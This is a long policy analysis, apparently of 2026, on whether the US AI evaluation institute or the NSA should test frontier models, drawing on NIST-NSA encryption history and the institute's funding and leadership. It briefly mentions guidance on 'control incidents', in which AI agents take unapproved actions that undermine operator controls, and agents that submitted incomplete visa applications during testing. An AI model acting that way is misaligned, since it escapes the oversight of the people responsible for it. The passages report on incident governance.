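Tests that use newly discovered software flaws need to be kept secret only until the software's maker has fixed the flaw. The tester can usually publish the task afterwards. Companies keep flaws quiet in this way, without security clearances, when they report them to each other. Other hacking tests use old flaws that anyone can look up, and these need secrecy only to keep the questions out of training data.

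A tester can hold questions back without classifying them. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST launched a programme in July 2026 to measure models with "sequestered" data, which developers do not see in advance. Classification also prevents scientists without clearance from checking whether the test was any good.

Mythos counts against the argument that security agencies should do the testing because of their secret expertise. Anthropic discovered the model's hacking ability itself, apparently without the NSA's secrets, so the most important warning about AI and hacking came from a private company. The October guidance on runaway agents is also public, and a civilian laboratory can test for the "control incidents" it describes. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the guidance defines these as incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that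 nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's controls.

Defenders of agency testing can reasonably answer that finding out whether a model is good at hacking may not require secret information, but finding out whether it would help a particular enemy often does, as with the water plant. This gives the NSA a strong claim to interpret the results. It is a weaker reason for the NSA to run every test, since the institute's agreements with developers already let the institute work in classified settings with experts from other agencies. The defenders could reply that if the decisive part of the work happens in the NSA's rooms with the NSA's staff, putting a Commerce official in charge only adds an administrative step. That is a fair point about hacking, but it is much weaker for biology, where many of the experts work in universities and health agencies.

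### Using a model and judging it

The NSA would be judging products that it wants for its own work. DiMolfetta reported that officials had told The New York Times the agency was testing versions of Mythos on the defences of American military networks. It was also assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. In September the agency's cybersecurity chief said that AI would make tasks that take days or weeks "much faster", according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

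An agency that wants early access to a model has a reason to set the threshold low. During the 30 days of government access, the NSA might find software flaws that banks and utilities don't know about. It could report them to the software's makers or keep some for spying, and keeping them would defeat the purpose of an early warning.

The NSA also has a reason to be lenient. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency lost access to the model in June. His August article attributes the loss to the export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration. Either way, a government decision about a company took away a tool the NSA was using. An official who remembers that may hesitate to describe the next model as too dangerous to release.

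Anthropic has a particular reason to worry about fairness. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA's director now decides whether Anthropic's models count as covered. He may decide fairly, but because the benchmark is secret, the company would find it hard to prove if he didn't.

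The defenders' simplest reply is that the director has a narrow job. He decides whether a model is very good at hacking, he must consult officials outside his department, and the company can release the model whatever he decides. This is only partly reassuring, because the government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models in June, and an NSA finding could presumably support a similar step.

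Another reply is that people who know how to attack are the best judges of an attack, and that the NSA defends networks as well as breaking into them. There is some recent evidence that it takes defence seriously. In late 2026 the agency announced that AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use, and it urged organisations to move to newer NIST standards, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. An agency that reads other countries' messages might have preferred to keep the discoveries quiet. But this was a much easier test of its impartiality than a flaw that only the NSA knew about would be, because several companies already knew and Anthropic had published its own findings a few days earlier.

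Defenders can also point out that the civilian institute has conflicts of its own. It depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models, which gives it a reason to please those companies. An intelligence agency has less reason to please them but may be too close to the users of AI, so the choice of evaluator is partly a choice between these two risks.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes reducing the NSA's conflict of interest by having the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, but the NSA's judgements would get a technical check that they now lack. However, the centres named in the proposal already work under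 Defense Department contracts, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the department.

### Would developers share as freely?

AI companies already share models and findings with security bodies. OpenAI gives advanced cybersecurity models to NATO's communications agency and to national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. NATO has used as many as 300 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in a month. Anthropic let the NSA use Mythos even while it was fighting the Pentagon in court. Companies also took their discoveries about encryption to the NSA, probably because few others could judge how serious the discoveries were.

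In most of these cases, a company is helping a customer or asking an expert for advice. Handing over an unreleased model for an official verdict is riskier for the company. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models and what their own red-teaming found. The framework may also limit employees' access to a model during the review, and Nolan thinks this includes the developer's own staff. If she is right, a company would lose some use of its best model for up to a month.

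Testing by an intelligence agency could also put off foreign customers. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that such an opaque system, run mainly by an intelligence agency, undermines public trust in the United States and abroad. A European bank might wonder what else the NSA did with a model during those 30 days. A company can answer that more easily if a standards office ran the test.

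Defenders would say a contract can deal with most of this. The order makes the government's access subject to conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and use, so a developer could insist that the NSA use the test copy only for testing. That promise might satisfy the developer, but it would do little to reassure the foreign bank while the framework remains secret.

In their October guidance, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask developers to report incidents with runaway agents voluntarily to both the institute and the NSA's centre, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. These reports may show which office developers prefer to deal with. If companies send the institute full accounts and the NSA short ones, that would count against moving the testing. If the reports are equally good, one of the main practical arguments for keeping a civilian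 office between developers and the security agencies would be much weaker.

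## The case for keeping the evaluator independent of security agencies

A developer knows its own model well enough to judge a government test of it, but a bank, a foreign ministry or a member of Congress usually has to take the tester's word. Advocates of an independent evaluator think this trust gives a test most of its value. If the evaluator depends on an agency with secret aims, outsiders will believe it less, even when its work is sound.

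Suppose a bank thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is dangerous. A tester who judges 90% of models correctly reports that the model is safe, and the bank lowers its estimate of the danger to 10%. If the bank also thinks there is a 25% chance that a hidden interest would make the tester report "safe" whatever it found, the same report lowers the estimate only to 26%. The bank learns less even if the tester was completely honest, because the bank cannot know that.

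Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, applies the argument to Trump's June order, predicting in Tech Policy Press that "very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems". She points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. When the government approves drugs or checks vehicle safety, it publishes criteria or keeps records that courts and journalists can examine later. Hickok wanted an order that set up a public standard for evaluating AI.

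Guariglia (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, objects that secrecy stops the public and lawmakers from learning when generative AI models make mistakes. He was writing about the government's own use of AI, but secrecy can also hide mistakes in an evaluator's tests. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". She was commenting on the institute's informal new reporting line to the White House, so for her independence also means distance from politicians.

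Whitford (2026) reported in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* that some technology firms shared the policy groups' concern about the government's lack of openness. When NIST announced its May agreements with developers, it called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential.

NIST has worked closely with the NSA on encryption, and that history is the best available evidence of how such a relationship affects a civilian body's reputation.

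### The Data Encryption Standard

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1973 NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, asked for an encryption method that the government could use for all its unclassified data. Few people replied, so the Bureau asked again in 1974, and IBM submitted the method that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The Bureau asked the NSA to help judge it.

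According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), the NSA convinced IBM that a shorter key would be enough for the Data Encryption Standard, and indirectly helped with its "S-boxes", which do much of the scrambling. At the NSA's request, IBM then kept quiet about some of what the agency had learned in testing.

Critics alleged that the NSA had tampered with the method to create a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only the agency could use. The committee's staff interviewed officials and scientists and concluded that the NSA had not done so, but outsiders could not confirm this themselves. Experts at a 1977 workshop judged the method sound but complained that they could not fully assess it because IBM would not share all its design criteria.

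Years later, academic researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking encryption methods like DES, and found that the secret change to the S-boxes had strengthened DES against it. Seven outside experts reviewed this history for NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, which published their findings in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). One of them, Steve Lipner of Microsoft, wrote that IBM's original S-boxes would have left DES much weaker against anyone who knew of the attack.

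The shorter key, by contrast, made DES easier to break, because each binary digit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. IBM's earlier cipher, Lucifer, had a 128-digit key, and DES has a 56-digit one. According to Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and another of the seven, the first proposal for DES had a 64-digit key. If so, the cut made trying every key 256 times easier. Felten knew of no technical reason for the cut, and NIST had no written record of how the decision was made. Lipner thinks a shorter key made the cipher easier to build into the hardware of the time, though he is comparing 56 digits with 128.

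Most of the scientists the Senate staff consulted expected the DES key to be adequate for at least five to ten years. One scientist at a 1976 workshop argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every key in a day. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the 2014 panel, wrote that the key was obviously too short by the 1980s, yet the government did not withdraw its support for DES until 2004.

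The NSA improved one part of DES and weakened another, and for years the public could not tell which was which. Lipner traces nearly forty years of suspicion about NIST's standards to DES. Some of that suspicion was about the S-boxes, which the NSA had improved.

### The 1987 Act and the 1989 agreement

In 1984, President Reagan gave the NSA control over all government computer systems holding "sensitive but unclassified" information. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a history by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, describes how Congress reversed this three years later. The act made the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed NIST, responsible for standards to protect such information, with technical advice from the NSA. The president could overrule a standard, but could not delegate that power and had to notify two congressional committees.

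In March 1989 the heads of NIST and the NSA signed an agreement on how to carry out the Act. It created a working group of three members from each agency to review planned security techniques before NIST made them public. If the two sides could not settle an issue within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it might then go to the president through the National Security Council. Nobody could act on the issue in the meantime.

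NIST's acting director, Raymond Kammer, said the agreement between NIST and the NSA "provides a structure for discussions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). But Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, told Congress on behalf of the GAO that the agreement appeared to give the NSA more than the consulting role Congress had intended. The president might block a standard before NIST issued it, without Congress hearing of it. NIST also promised to accept the NSA's ratings of secure computer systems without evaluating them again.

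NIST answered that the review covered only proposed research in new areas and gave the working group no power to approve standards. Socolar replied that the NSA could still delay a project for a long time. He also acknowledged that firm leadership at Commerce might keep NIST in control regardless of the agreement's wording. EPIC is more critical, saying the agreement purported to return to the NSA the authority Congress had given NIST.

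According to EPIC, the working group later developed the Digital Signature Standard and the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but left government agencies with the keys to decrypt them. The NSA designed the signature standard to sign messages but not encrypt them. Lipner, who worked for a technology vendor at the time, recalls speculation that the aim was to slow the spread of encryption. Almost all companies chose a rival method.

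A 2010 agreement replaced a 1989 agreement. Felten quotes the main clause of each. The 2010 clause keeps the review before publication but has no 60-day appeal or freeze.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Even very strong encryption gives little protection if an attacker can predict the numbers used to make its keys. In 2006 NIST published a guideline with four methods of generating unpredictable numbers, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG. This method used fixed constants that the NSA had supplied, and whoever chose them could have picked values that let them predict its output.

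NIST had plenty of warning. When its staff asked in 2004 where the constants came from, they were told that the NSA had said not to discuss it. By 2005, members of the industry committee working on a parallel standard knew that a trapdoor was possible. In 2006, researchers showed that the method's output was not properly random. A prominent talk at a cryptography conference covered the possible trapdoor in August 2007, and the security writer Bruce Schneier discussed it in *Wired* that November. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the method.

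NIST let users generate their own constants, but the guideline recommended the NSA's, and a product had to include those to obtain NIST's validation. NIST staff told the 2014 panel that they had left the method mostly unchanged because the Defense Department was already using it and they thought a trapdoor was unlikely. They now believed they should have asked whether to include a method that could have a trapdoor, instead of whether it had one.

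In September 2013 the press reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to put weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and it withdrew its support in April 2014. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) notes that few people used the generator, because experts had long suspected it, but the news cast doubt on NIST's standing as an independent scientific agency.

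The experts on the 2014 panel disagreed about what the NSA had done. Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor, and that NIST had believed in good faith that there was none. Lipner saw no clear signs that either agency had deliberately tried to undermine the method. Preneel called NIST negligent and said he had too little information to decide whether it was complicit. The panel lacked some of the documents, partly because the NSA was still reviewing its correspondence with NIST before release.

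The argument for independence may not depend much on who was right. Felten wrote that NIST would have made a mistake even if it had known there was no trapdoor, because the appearance of one made people less willing to adopt the standard. A civilian body can lose its reputation this way without anyone proving that its work was bad.

NIST had no expert in the relevant mathematics on its staff at the time, and its people were busy with other parts of the guideline. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014) gives this shortage and too much trust in the NSA as the reasons NIST ignored the warnings. Nobody appears to have ordered NIST to defer to the NSA.

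### What NIST changed

The 2014 panel still did not recommend a break with the NSA. Felten and Lipner both wanted NIST to keep using the agency's expertise. Felten cited SHA, a standard for checking that nobody has altered a file, which the NSA had helped strengthen. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology concluded that NIST could seek the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it and reject it when necessary. Vint Cerf of Google, an internet pioneer, added that the NSA must not have a veto over NIST or appear to have one.

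Lipner's proposals were the most practical. He said NIST should record every objection to a draft and resolve it before issuing the standard. If the NSA carried out a classified evaluation, NIST should also publish an unclassified one with consistent results. He wanted serious disputes to go to the White House, so that junior staff did not have to give way to more senior people from another agency. He also recommended open competitions, such as the one held to replace DES, in which researchers from around the world submitted designs and attacked each other's.

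One of NIST's first actions was to remove Dual_EC_DRBG from its draft guideline (NIST, 2014). It also began to require each standard to acknowledge all of the NSA's contributions, which earlier standards had not always done. NIST put its briefings to the panel online and later reported changes to its processes and investments (NIST, 2015). It still had to consult the NSA because a 2002 law on federal information security requires it.

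The reforms seem to have helped. Technology companies backed the NSA's recent call to adopt newer NIST encryption standards, which they probably would not have done if they still expected to find trapdoors in them. The history gives both sides some support, since the NSA's secret knowledge improved a public standard but its undisclosed influence damaged NIST. The remedy was to disclose that influence and give NIST enough experts to resist it.

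### How well the comparison fits AI testing

The US institute is part of NIST, which says the institute's duties include working with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluations. The NSA still has both a defensive and a spying mission. Its threshold for covered models is secret, so outsiders have to trust that the agency chose it for the stated reason, as they do with the constants, whose origin is also secret.

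The institute also lacks experts in some of the subjects it tests, as NIST did in 2006. It can hire hacking experts if it has the money, but it can hardly do the same for nuclear weapons.

The comparison is weaker for the harm that secret influence could do. Companies build a standard into their products and leave it there for years, often after NIST has withdrawn it. A trapdoor in a standard would let the NSA read the messages of everyone who used it, and might also expose them to other attackers. A distorted test result, which isn't built into products, would mislead people about one model, perhaps for a few months, and the NSA would gain much less from it. The NSA might still have reasons to distort a result, because it uses some models itself.

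Cryptographers publicly described the possible trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG six years before the Snowden leaks, which they could do because NIST had published the method. Outsiders could not examine a classified benchmark in this way. Anyone could still run their own tests on a model once it is public, which might expose a badly wrong verdict, but they could not repeat a test of the version without safeguards.

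AI testers can't be as open as cryptographers. A good encryption method stays secure even if everything but the key is public, but testers have to hide their questions from developers. An evaluator can still publish its methods and scores, and name the agencies that helped, without publishing every question.

### Can an independent evaluator survive?

Supporters of patronage can reply that a trusted evaluator is no use if it is shut down. NIST could recover from its trouble with the NSA because it was a large agency with duties set by law. The US institute has neither advantage. Some people told the Associated Press that moving closer to Trump might bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money, and moving closer to the security agencies could do the same.

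The institute also has supporters outside the security agencies. In May 2025 universities, think tanks and civil-society groups, including Carnegie Mellon University and the National Fair Housing Alliance, signed a letter supporting NIST's funding (Public Knowledge, 2025). Commerce officials defended their department's role in May 2026 by resisting a White House proposal to put an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community (Defense One, 2026).

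Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials in June asking that the institute be free to publish its research "to the extent possible". In the same letter, Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and asked the administration to let the two bodies work together. He evidently saw no conflict between these requests, and his position is close to the 2014 panel's.

It is hard to know how much such supporters can do. A letter from a senator or a university is easier to ignore than an objection from the NSA's director would be, if the director made one. Anthropic also signed the 2025 letter, and an evaluator that owes its budget to the companies it tests has its own credibility problem. Private evaluation firms have the same problem, since the Associated Press reports that the large AI companies can limit the firms' access and do without their evaluations.

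Those who favour independence therefore want it protected by law. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. A House bill would take the smaller step of putting the existing institute into law. But a statute alone may not be enough. Congress gave NIST clear authority in the Computer Security Act of 1987, and within two years NIST's own acting director signed the disputed agreement. A new law would work better if it also limited what the evaluator's director could concede to another agency, or required any such agreement to be published.

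Another safeguard is a separate budget line, which makes a cut more visible. The institute already has something similar, because Congress set aside $10 million for it within NIST's $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to a letter from House members published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). But a protected budget can still be too small. The 2014 panel repeatedly urged NIST to employ more experts of its own, and an AI evaluator that can't afford them will defer to the agencies whatever its legal status.

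Published rules for consultation would have much smaller drawbacks. The institute could publish its agreements with each security agency. Its reports could name the agencies that supplied tasks, experts or comments, and disclose that an agency had asked for changes. The institute would have the final say on its findings. Where part of a test was classified, it could follow Lipner's advice and release an unclassified account consistent with the secret one.

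The Federation of American Scientists proposes something similar for the June order's "trusted partners". NIST would publish the criteria for choosing them, after consulting the directors of the NSA and CISA. The agencies would still have influence, but outsiders could see the criteria and object to them.

Rules like these can work only if the evaluator publishes its findings, and the US institute stopped doing so in 2026.

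## Whether security work has protected the US institute

The US institute is still open after a change of president, two changes of name and a reported plan to fire some of its staff. It kept its security work throughout, so supporters of patronage can count its survival as a success. But other people also had reasons to keep the institute open, and an office can stay open while losing funding, freedom or influence.

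### The threat in 2025

Trump revoked the executive order behind the institute on his first day in office in January 2025, but he left Biden's national security memorandum, NSM-25, in place until June 2026. The institute's security duties therefore had a firmer basis than the rest of its work for more than a year.

At the AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The institute's staff had not been invited. A week later, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) described the institute as a target in the administration's mass firing of probationary employees, who are still in the trial period of a federal job. The institute was little more than a year old, so it probably had many of them.

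Advocacy groups publicly objected to the cuts. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) that closing the institute would not make American AI companies more competitive. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the cuts, if confirmed, would badly weaken the government's ability to study AI's dangers. Fortune put his comments under the heading "A gift to China", so the institute's defenders were already appealing to national rivalry.

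The institute survived, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes his statement, which is odd evidence for supporters of patronage to rely on. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", then promised that the institute would keep commercial AI secure to national security standards. He seems to have objected to rules that Biden had justified on security grounds, but kept the tests.

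The AI Action Plan followed in July with its seventeen tasks. The institute revised its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the plan and Lutnick's instructions, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Much of the daily work probably stayed the same. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to make the institute permanent by law, said in January 2026 that it had "many of the same functions" under both presidents, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

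### Four explanations

At least four things could explain why the institute survived 2025, and each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Its security value | Officials keep the security tasks, security agencies object to cuts, and the institute's standing rises when AI looks more dangerous |
| Developers' support | Companies keep up their voluntary agreements and lobby for the institute |
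| Lutnick's interest | The institute does well when he has influence in the White House and badly when he does not |
| Its low cost | Nobody tries very hard to close the institute or to enlarge it |

The events of 2025 fit well with the view that security work protected the institute. That February, Axios listed national security, innovation and competition among the main forces in White House AI policy. An office that tested models for hacking and weapons risks was easier to justify than one named after safety, and both Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House's AI Action Plan kept those tests.

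The explanation that security work protects the institute does not fit 2026 well. If it were right, the institute's standing should have risen after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed governments that spring. Instead, the White House removed the institute's director and stopped its public reports, and Trump's June order on testing did not mention it. A weaker version of the explanation fits both years: a government that worries about AI wants the tests to continue, but its more powerful officials also want to control them.

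The developers behaved much as the second explanation predicts. Anthropic and OpenAI stayed, three more companies signed agreements in May 2026, and OpenAI lobbied for the institute in June. But their support is hard to separate from the value of the security work, because security testing is most of what the institute offers them.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had a more commercial reason for wanting the institute. He told Obernolte's hearing that putting it into law was an "important part of the larger AI agenda". But he wanted it to focus on standards, which he thought would help AI spread through many industries.

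The institute's fortunes have roughly followed Lutnick's influence. In 2025 he could redesign it as he liked. According to Transformer, he had less influence with the president than Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent or White House chief of staff Susie Wiles in the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models. Commerce officials had also resisted the plan for an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community. This explains who kept the institute, but not why. Lutnick might have valued its security work, its contacts with AI companies or simply having it in his department.

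The budget is the strongest evidence for the low-cost explanation. A bipartisan group of senators asked for $10 million for the institute in January 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*. That was about 0.6% of NIST's annual budget, which was then just over $1.6 billion. For fiscal 2026, Congress provided "up to $10 million", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Closing the institute would have saved very little, but its low cost does not explain why anyone would give it seventeen new tasks.

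Developers' cooperation and Lutnick's interest fit the events of the two years better than protection by the security agencies does. Security probably mattered in 2025 mainly because Lutnick could cite it as a reason for keeping an office that Biden had created. Having that justification is useful protection, but it does not require any agency to act as a patron.

### Three directors in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and held the post for four days. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report in The Hill that the White House pushed him out because of his ties to Anthropic, which was in conflict with the administration. Unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried said some officials also believed this. Mitchell first wrote that Burns would leave the institute but later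 corrected this, so he may have lost only the director's job.

The new director was therefore quite easy to remove, despite being technically qualified and running an office with security duties. The apparent reason was unrelated to the quality of the institute's tests. The institute's closeness to developers had helped it in 2025 but may have hurt it here, because the director came from a company that the White House disliked.

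His successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, according to Financial Express. He resigned in July after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. PYMNTS, again citing The Hill, reports that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. If so, his departure is much weaker evidence of trouble than Burns's removal. Arvind Raman, the acting head since then, is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University.

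The institute seems to have had little part in the main decisions during Fall's few months there. Transformer, citing Politico, names seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, including Bessent, Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Fall was not among them, though he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. In June, the institute seems to have tested an Anthropic model only days before the government took the model offline. Transformer concludes that the test had little influence on that decision.

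The White House also announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing weaknesses in software, but did not name the institute among the agencies developing it, according to a CNBC report that PYMNTS summarizes. The institute does similar work when it tests models for hacking ability. If security work reliably brought the institute new tasks and allies, this project should have been among the most likely to include it.

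### Who defended the institute in June?

The clearest test came in June, when Cairncross and other officials told the institute to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out the new order. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources described the order as a win for Cairncross and Bessent, who wanted security to have more weight in model evaluation. Other administration officials were upset that Cairncross was gaining influence over the process.

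OpenAI defended the institute most openly, in a policy document and in talks with officials. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, did not clearly support either side, since he warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow innovation. The institute's defenders inside the administration are anonymous, so where they worked is unknown.

Neither the Journal nor Transformer names a security agency that sided with the institute, though some of the anonymous officials may have worked for one. Agencies that intend to protect an office usually have some reason to object publicly, because doing so makes the next cut harder. But the NSA also had a reason to keep quiet, since the order let its director decide which models are covered.

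The institute could lose ground without the intelligence or defence agencies attacking it. The events of June do not show that these agencies turned against it, because Cairncross worked for the White House and Bessent ran the Treasury. But if the agencies defended the institute, reporters did not notice. The NSA and CISA, which wrote October's guidance with the institute, could draw on its knowledge without fighting over who controlled it or whether it published.

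In August, about two months after the reports stopped, members of Congress also began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the Associated Press's November story. Publication had not resumed by November.

### Closer to the White House

Anonymous officials at Commerce and the White House described October's reported plan to move three of the institute's officials to the White House. According to Reuters, a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the institute, while a White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with Commerce. Each account favors the official's own side. If the timing is right, Lutnick began sharing control at about the time the White House removed Burns.

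Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or soften the institute's findings to please AI companies. The opposing view is that closeness to the White House could bring the institute prominence and money. This view gets some support from the events of June, when the institute's tests had little effect on the decision about Anthropic's models. An evaluator's independence is of little use if nobody reads its results until after the decision, and the institute's leaders might have more influence if they worked beside the people making such decisions.

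The two managers may want different things from the institute, however. Kratsios had asked for a focus on standards, while Cairncross wanted security to play a larger part in testing. Cairncross left his post in November, so any influence the institute gained through him may already be gone. An informal reporting line also comes with no budget. Those who hope the institute will become more prominent would have a stronger case if the next budget request were larger, or if officials cited its tests when deciding what to do about a model.

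Trump's Super Intelligence Force makes the lines of authority harder to follow. Its leader, Jay Clayton, had his Senate confirmation hearing for director of national intelligence only in July, according to the Associated Press. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a reported charter with three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. The Force will report to Trump and Wiles. The White House had released few details of its work.

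The Force has 120 days to write a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible drawbacks of too much regulation. Those subjects overlap with the institute's, but neither the institute nor the Commerce Department is among the members and partner agencies that Hindustan Times names. Trump described a broader task when he announced the Force. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes him as saying it would coordinate the government's effort to keep America ahead, including its dealings with AI companies. In 2025 Lutnick had given the institute the lead role in those dealings.

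Clayton might still become the patron the institute has lacked. One of his priorities is a system for AI companies to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He pointed to a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Somebody will have to examine such reports to work out why the agents behaved as they did, and the institute already invites companies to submit them. But Clayton also oversees intelligence agencies that could do some of that work themselves.

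The administration's commitment to government testing is uncertain. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the June order with September's voluntary accord, which the law firm sees as a move towards "self-policing". If private auditors satisfy the White House, it will need the institute less, even if the security agencies find the institute useful.

### What survived

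The institute looks fairly safe. Transformer wrote in July that it "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined", and two people familiar with its work said it was still testing frontier models as before. Plans reported since then would change how it is managed or move some of its leaders. Security work is part of the reason it looks safe, because even an administration that disliked talk of AI safety wanted somebody to test models for hacking and weapons risks.

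The institute's budget has survived but not grown. In 2026 the institute had roughly the same yearly sum that senators had sought for it in early 2024, but more companies and tasks to handle. The federal technology loan helps for only two years. A security agency that depended on the institute's tests could have offered to pay for more of them, especially after Mythos appeared.

The institute's clearest loss is its independence. Within seven months, the White House removed a director, officials stopped the institute's reports, and staff began answering informally to a White House office, if the anonymous accounts are correct. The institute's security work did little to prevent any of this. In June it probably made matters worse, since Cairncross and Bessent wanted more control for security reasons.

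The institute's function has partly survived. Reuters reports that the institute has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, and Transformer had earlier reported a prediction that this role would be "crucial". The government can still have a new model skillfully tested, though the results may not affect what officials do.

This pattern makes sense if the security agencies are the institute's customers. They need test results and experienced testers, which are both still available, but not public reports or a permanent director who can refuse a request from the White House. An evaluator that relies on such customers should therefore expect them to do more to keep its laboratory open than to protect its independence.

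### Obernolte's bill

Congress made the main attempt to give the institute legal protection, and Obernolte's arguments depended little on national security. He said at the January hearing that it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to create another agency, and that the government needed one with a long-term mission. He also thought the institute's tests would help the regulators of particular industries.

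By June, security had become more prominent. Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) with Democrat Valerie Foushee and three Republicans. The bill would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation, replacing "Standards" with "Security". The June substitute text still uses the old name in one place by mistake.

Brian Babin, chairman of the House Science Committee, argued for the bill on security grounds. His *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* linked it to the Action Plan's goal of protecting critical infrastructure from hacking. According to the committee, it approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June, the same month in which officials stopped the institute's reports.

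Security alone does not explain the unanimous vote, because members were inclined to agree about AI. The committee also approved bills on research computing and AI-ready federal data by 29 to 0 that day. Members added some broader work to Obernolte's bill, including standards for AI agents and research on explaining how models reach their answers. Foushee withdrew an amendment on child safety assessments.

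The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which predates those additions, would give the security agencies a permanent part in the institute's work. The director would have to consult the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and members of the intelligence community. Tests under voluntary agreements with companies could be classified or unclassified. But the bill would not require the agencies to act as patrons by lending experts, sharing facilities or paying for anything.

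It would have prevented some of what happened in 2026. White House officials could not lawfully exclude the director from an interagency process on AI policy that they had convened. The director could send findings straight to the National Security Council and publish evaluations at his or her discretion. The institute would also have to work with other agencies and the director of national intelligence to define the AI systems it covered, then publish that definition.

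The bill gives the director much less protection. The Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director, and the text sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal. The White House could therefore remove another director as quickly as it removed Burns. A director who can be removed so easily may also decide that publication is not "appropriate" when a senior official objects. The whole provision would expire after five years.

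Money was the main difficulty. The bill authorizes $20 million a year, about twice the current amount, but Congress must still appropriate the money separately. Obernolte proposed raising the limit to $100 million because $20 million would be too little for the institute's duties, then withdrew the amendment. Babin thought an even higher figure might be right but did not want to endanger the bill. Transformer explains that a House rule kept the authorization under a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap of 15 specially hired technical experts.

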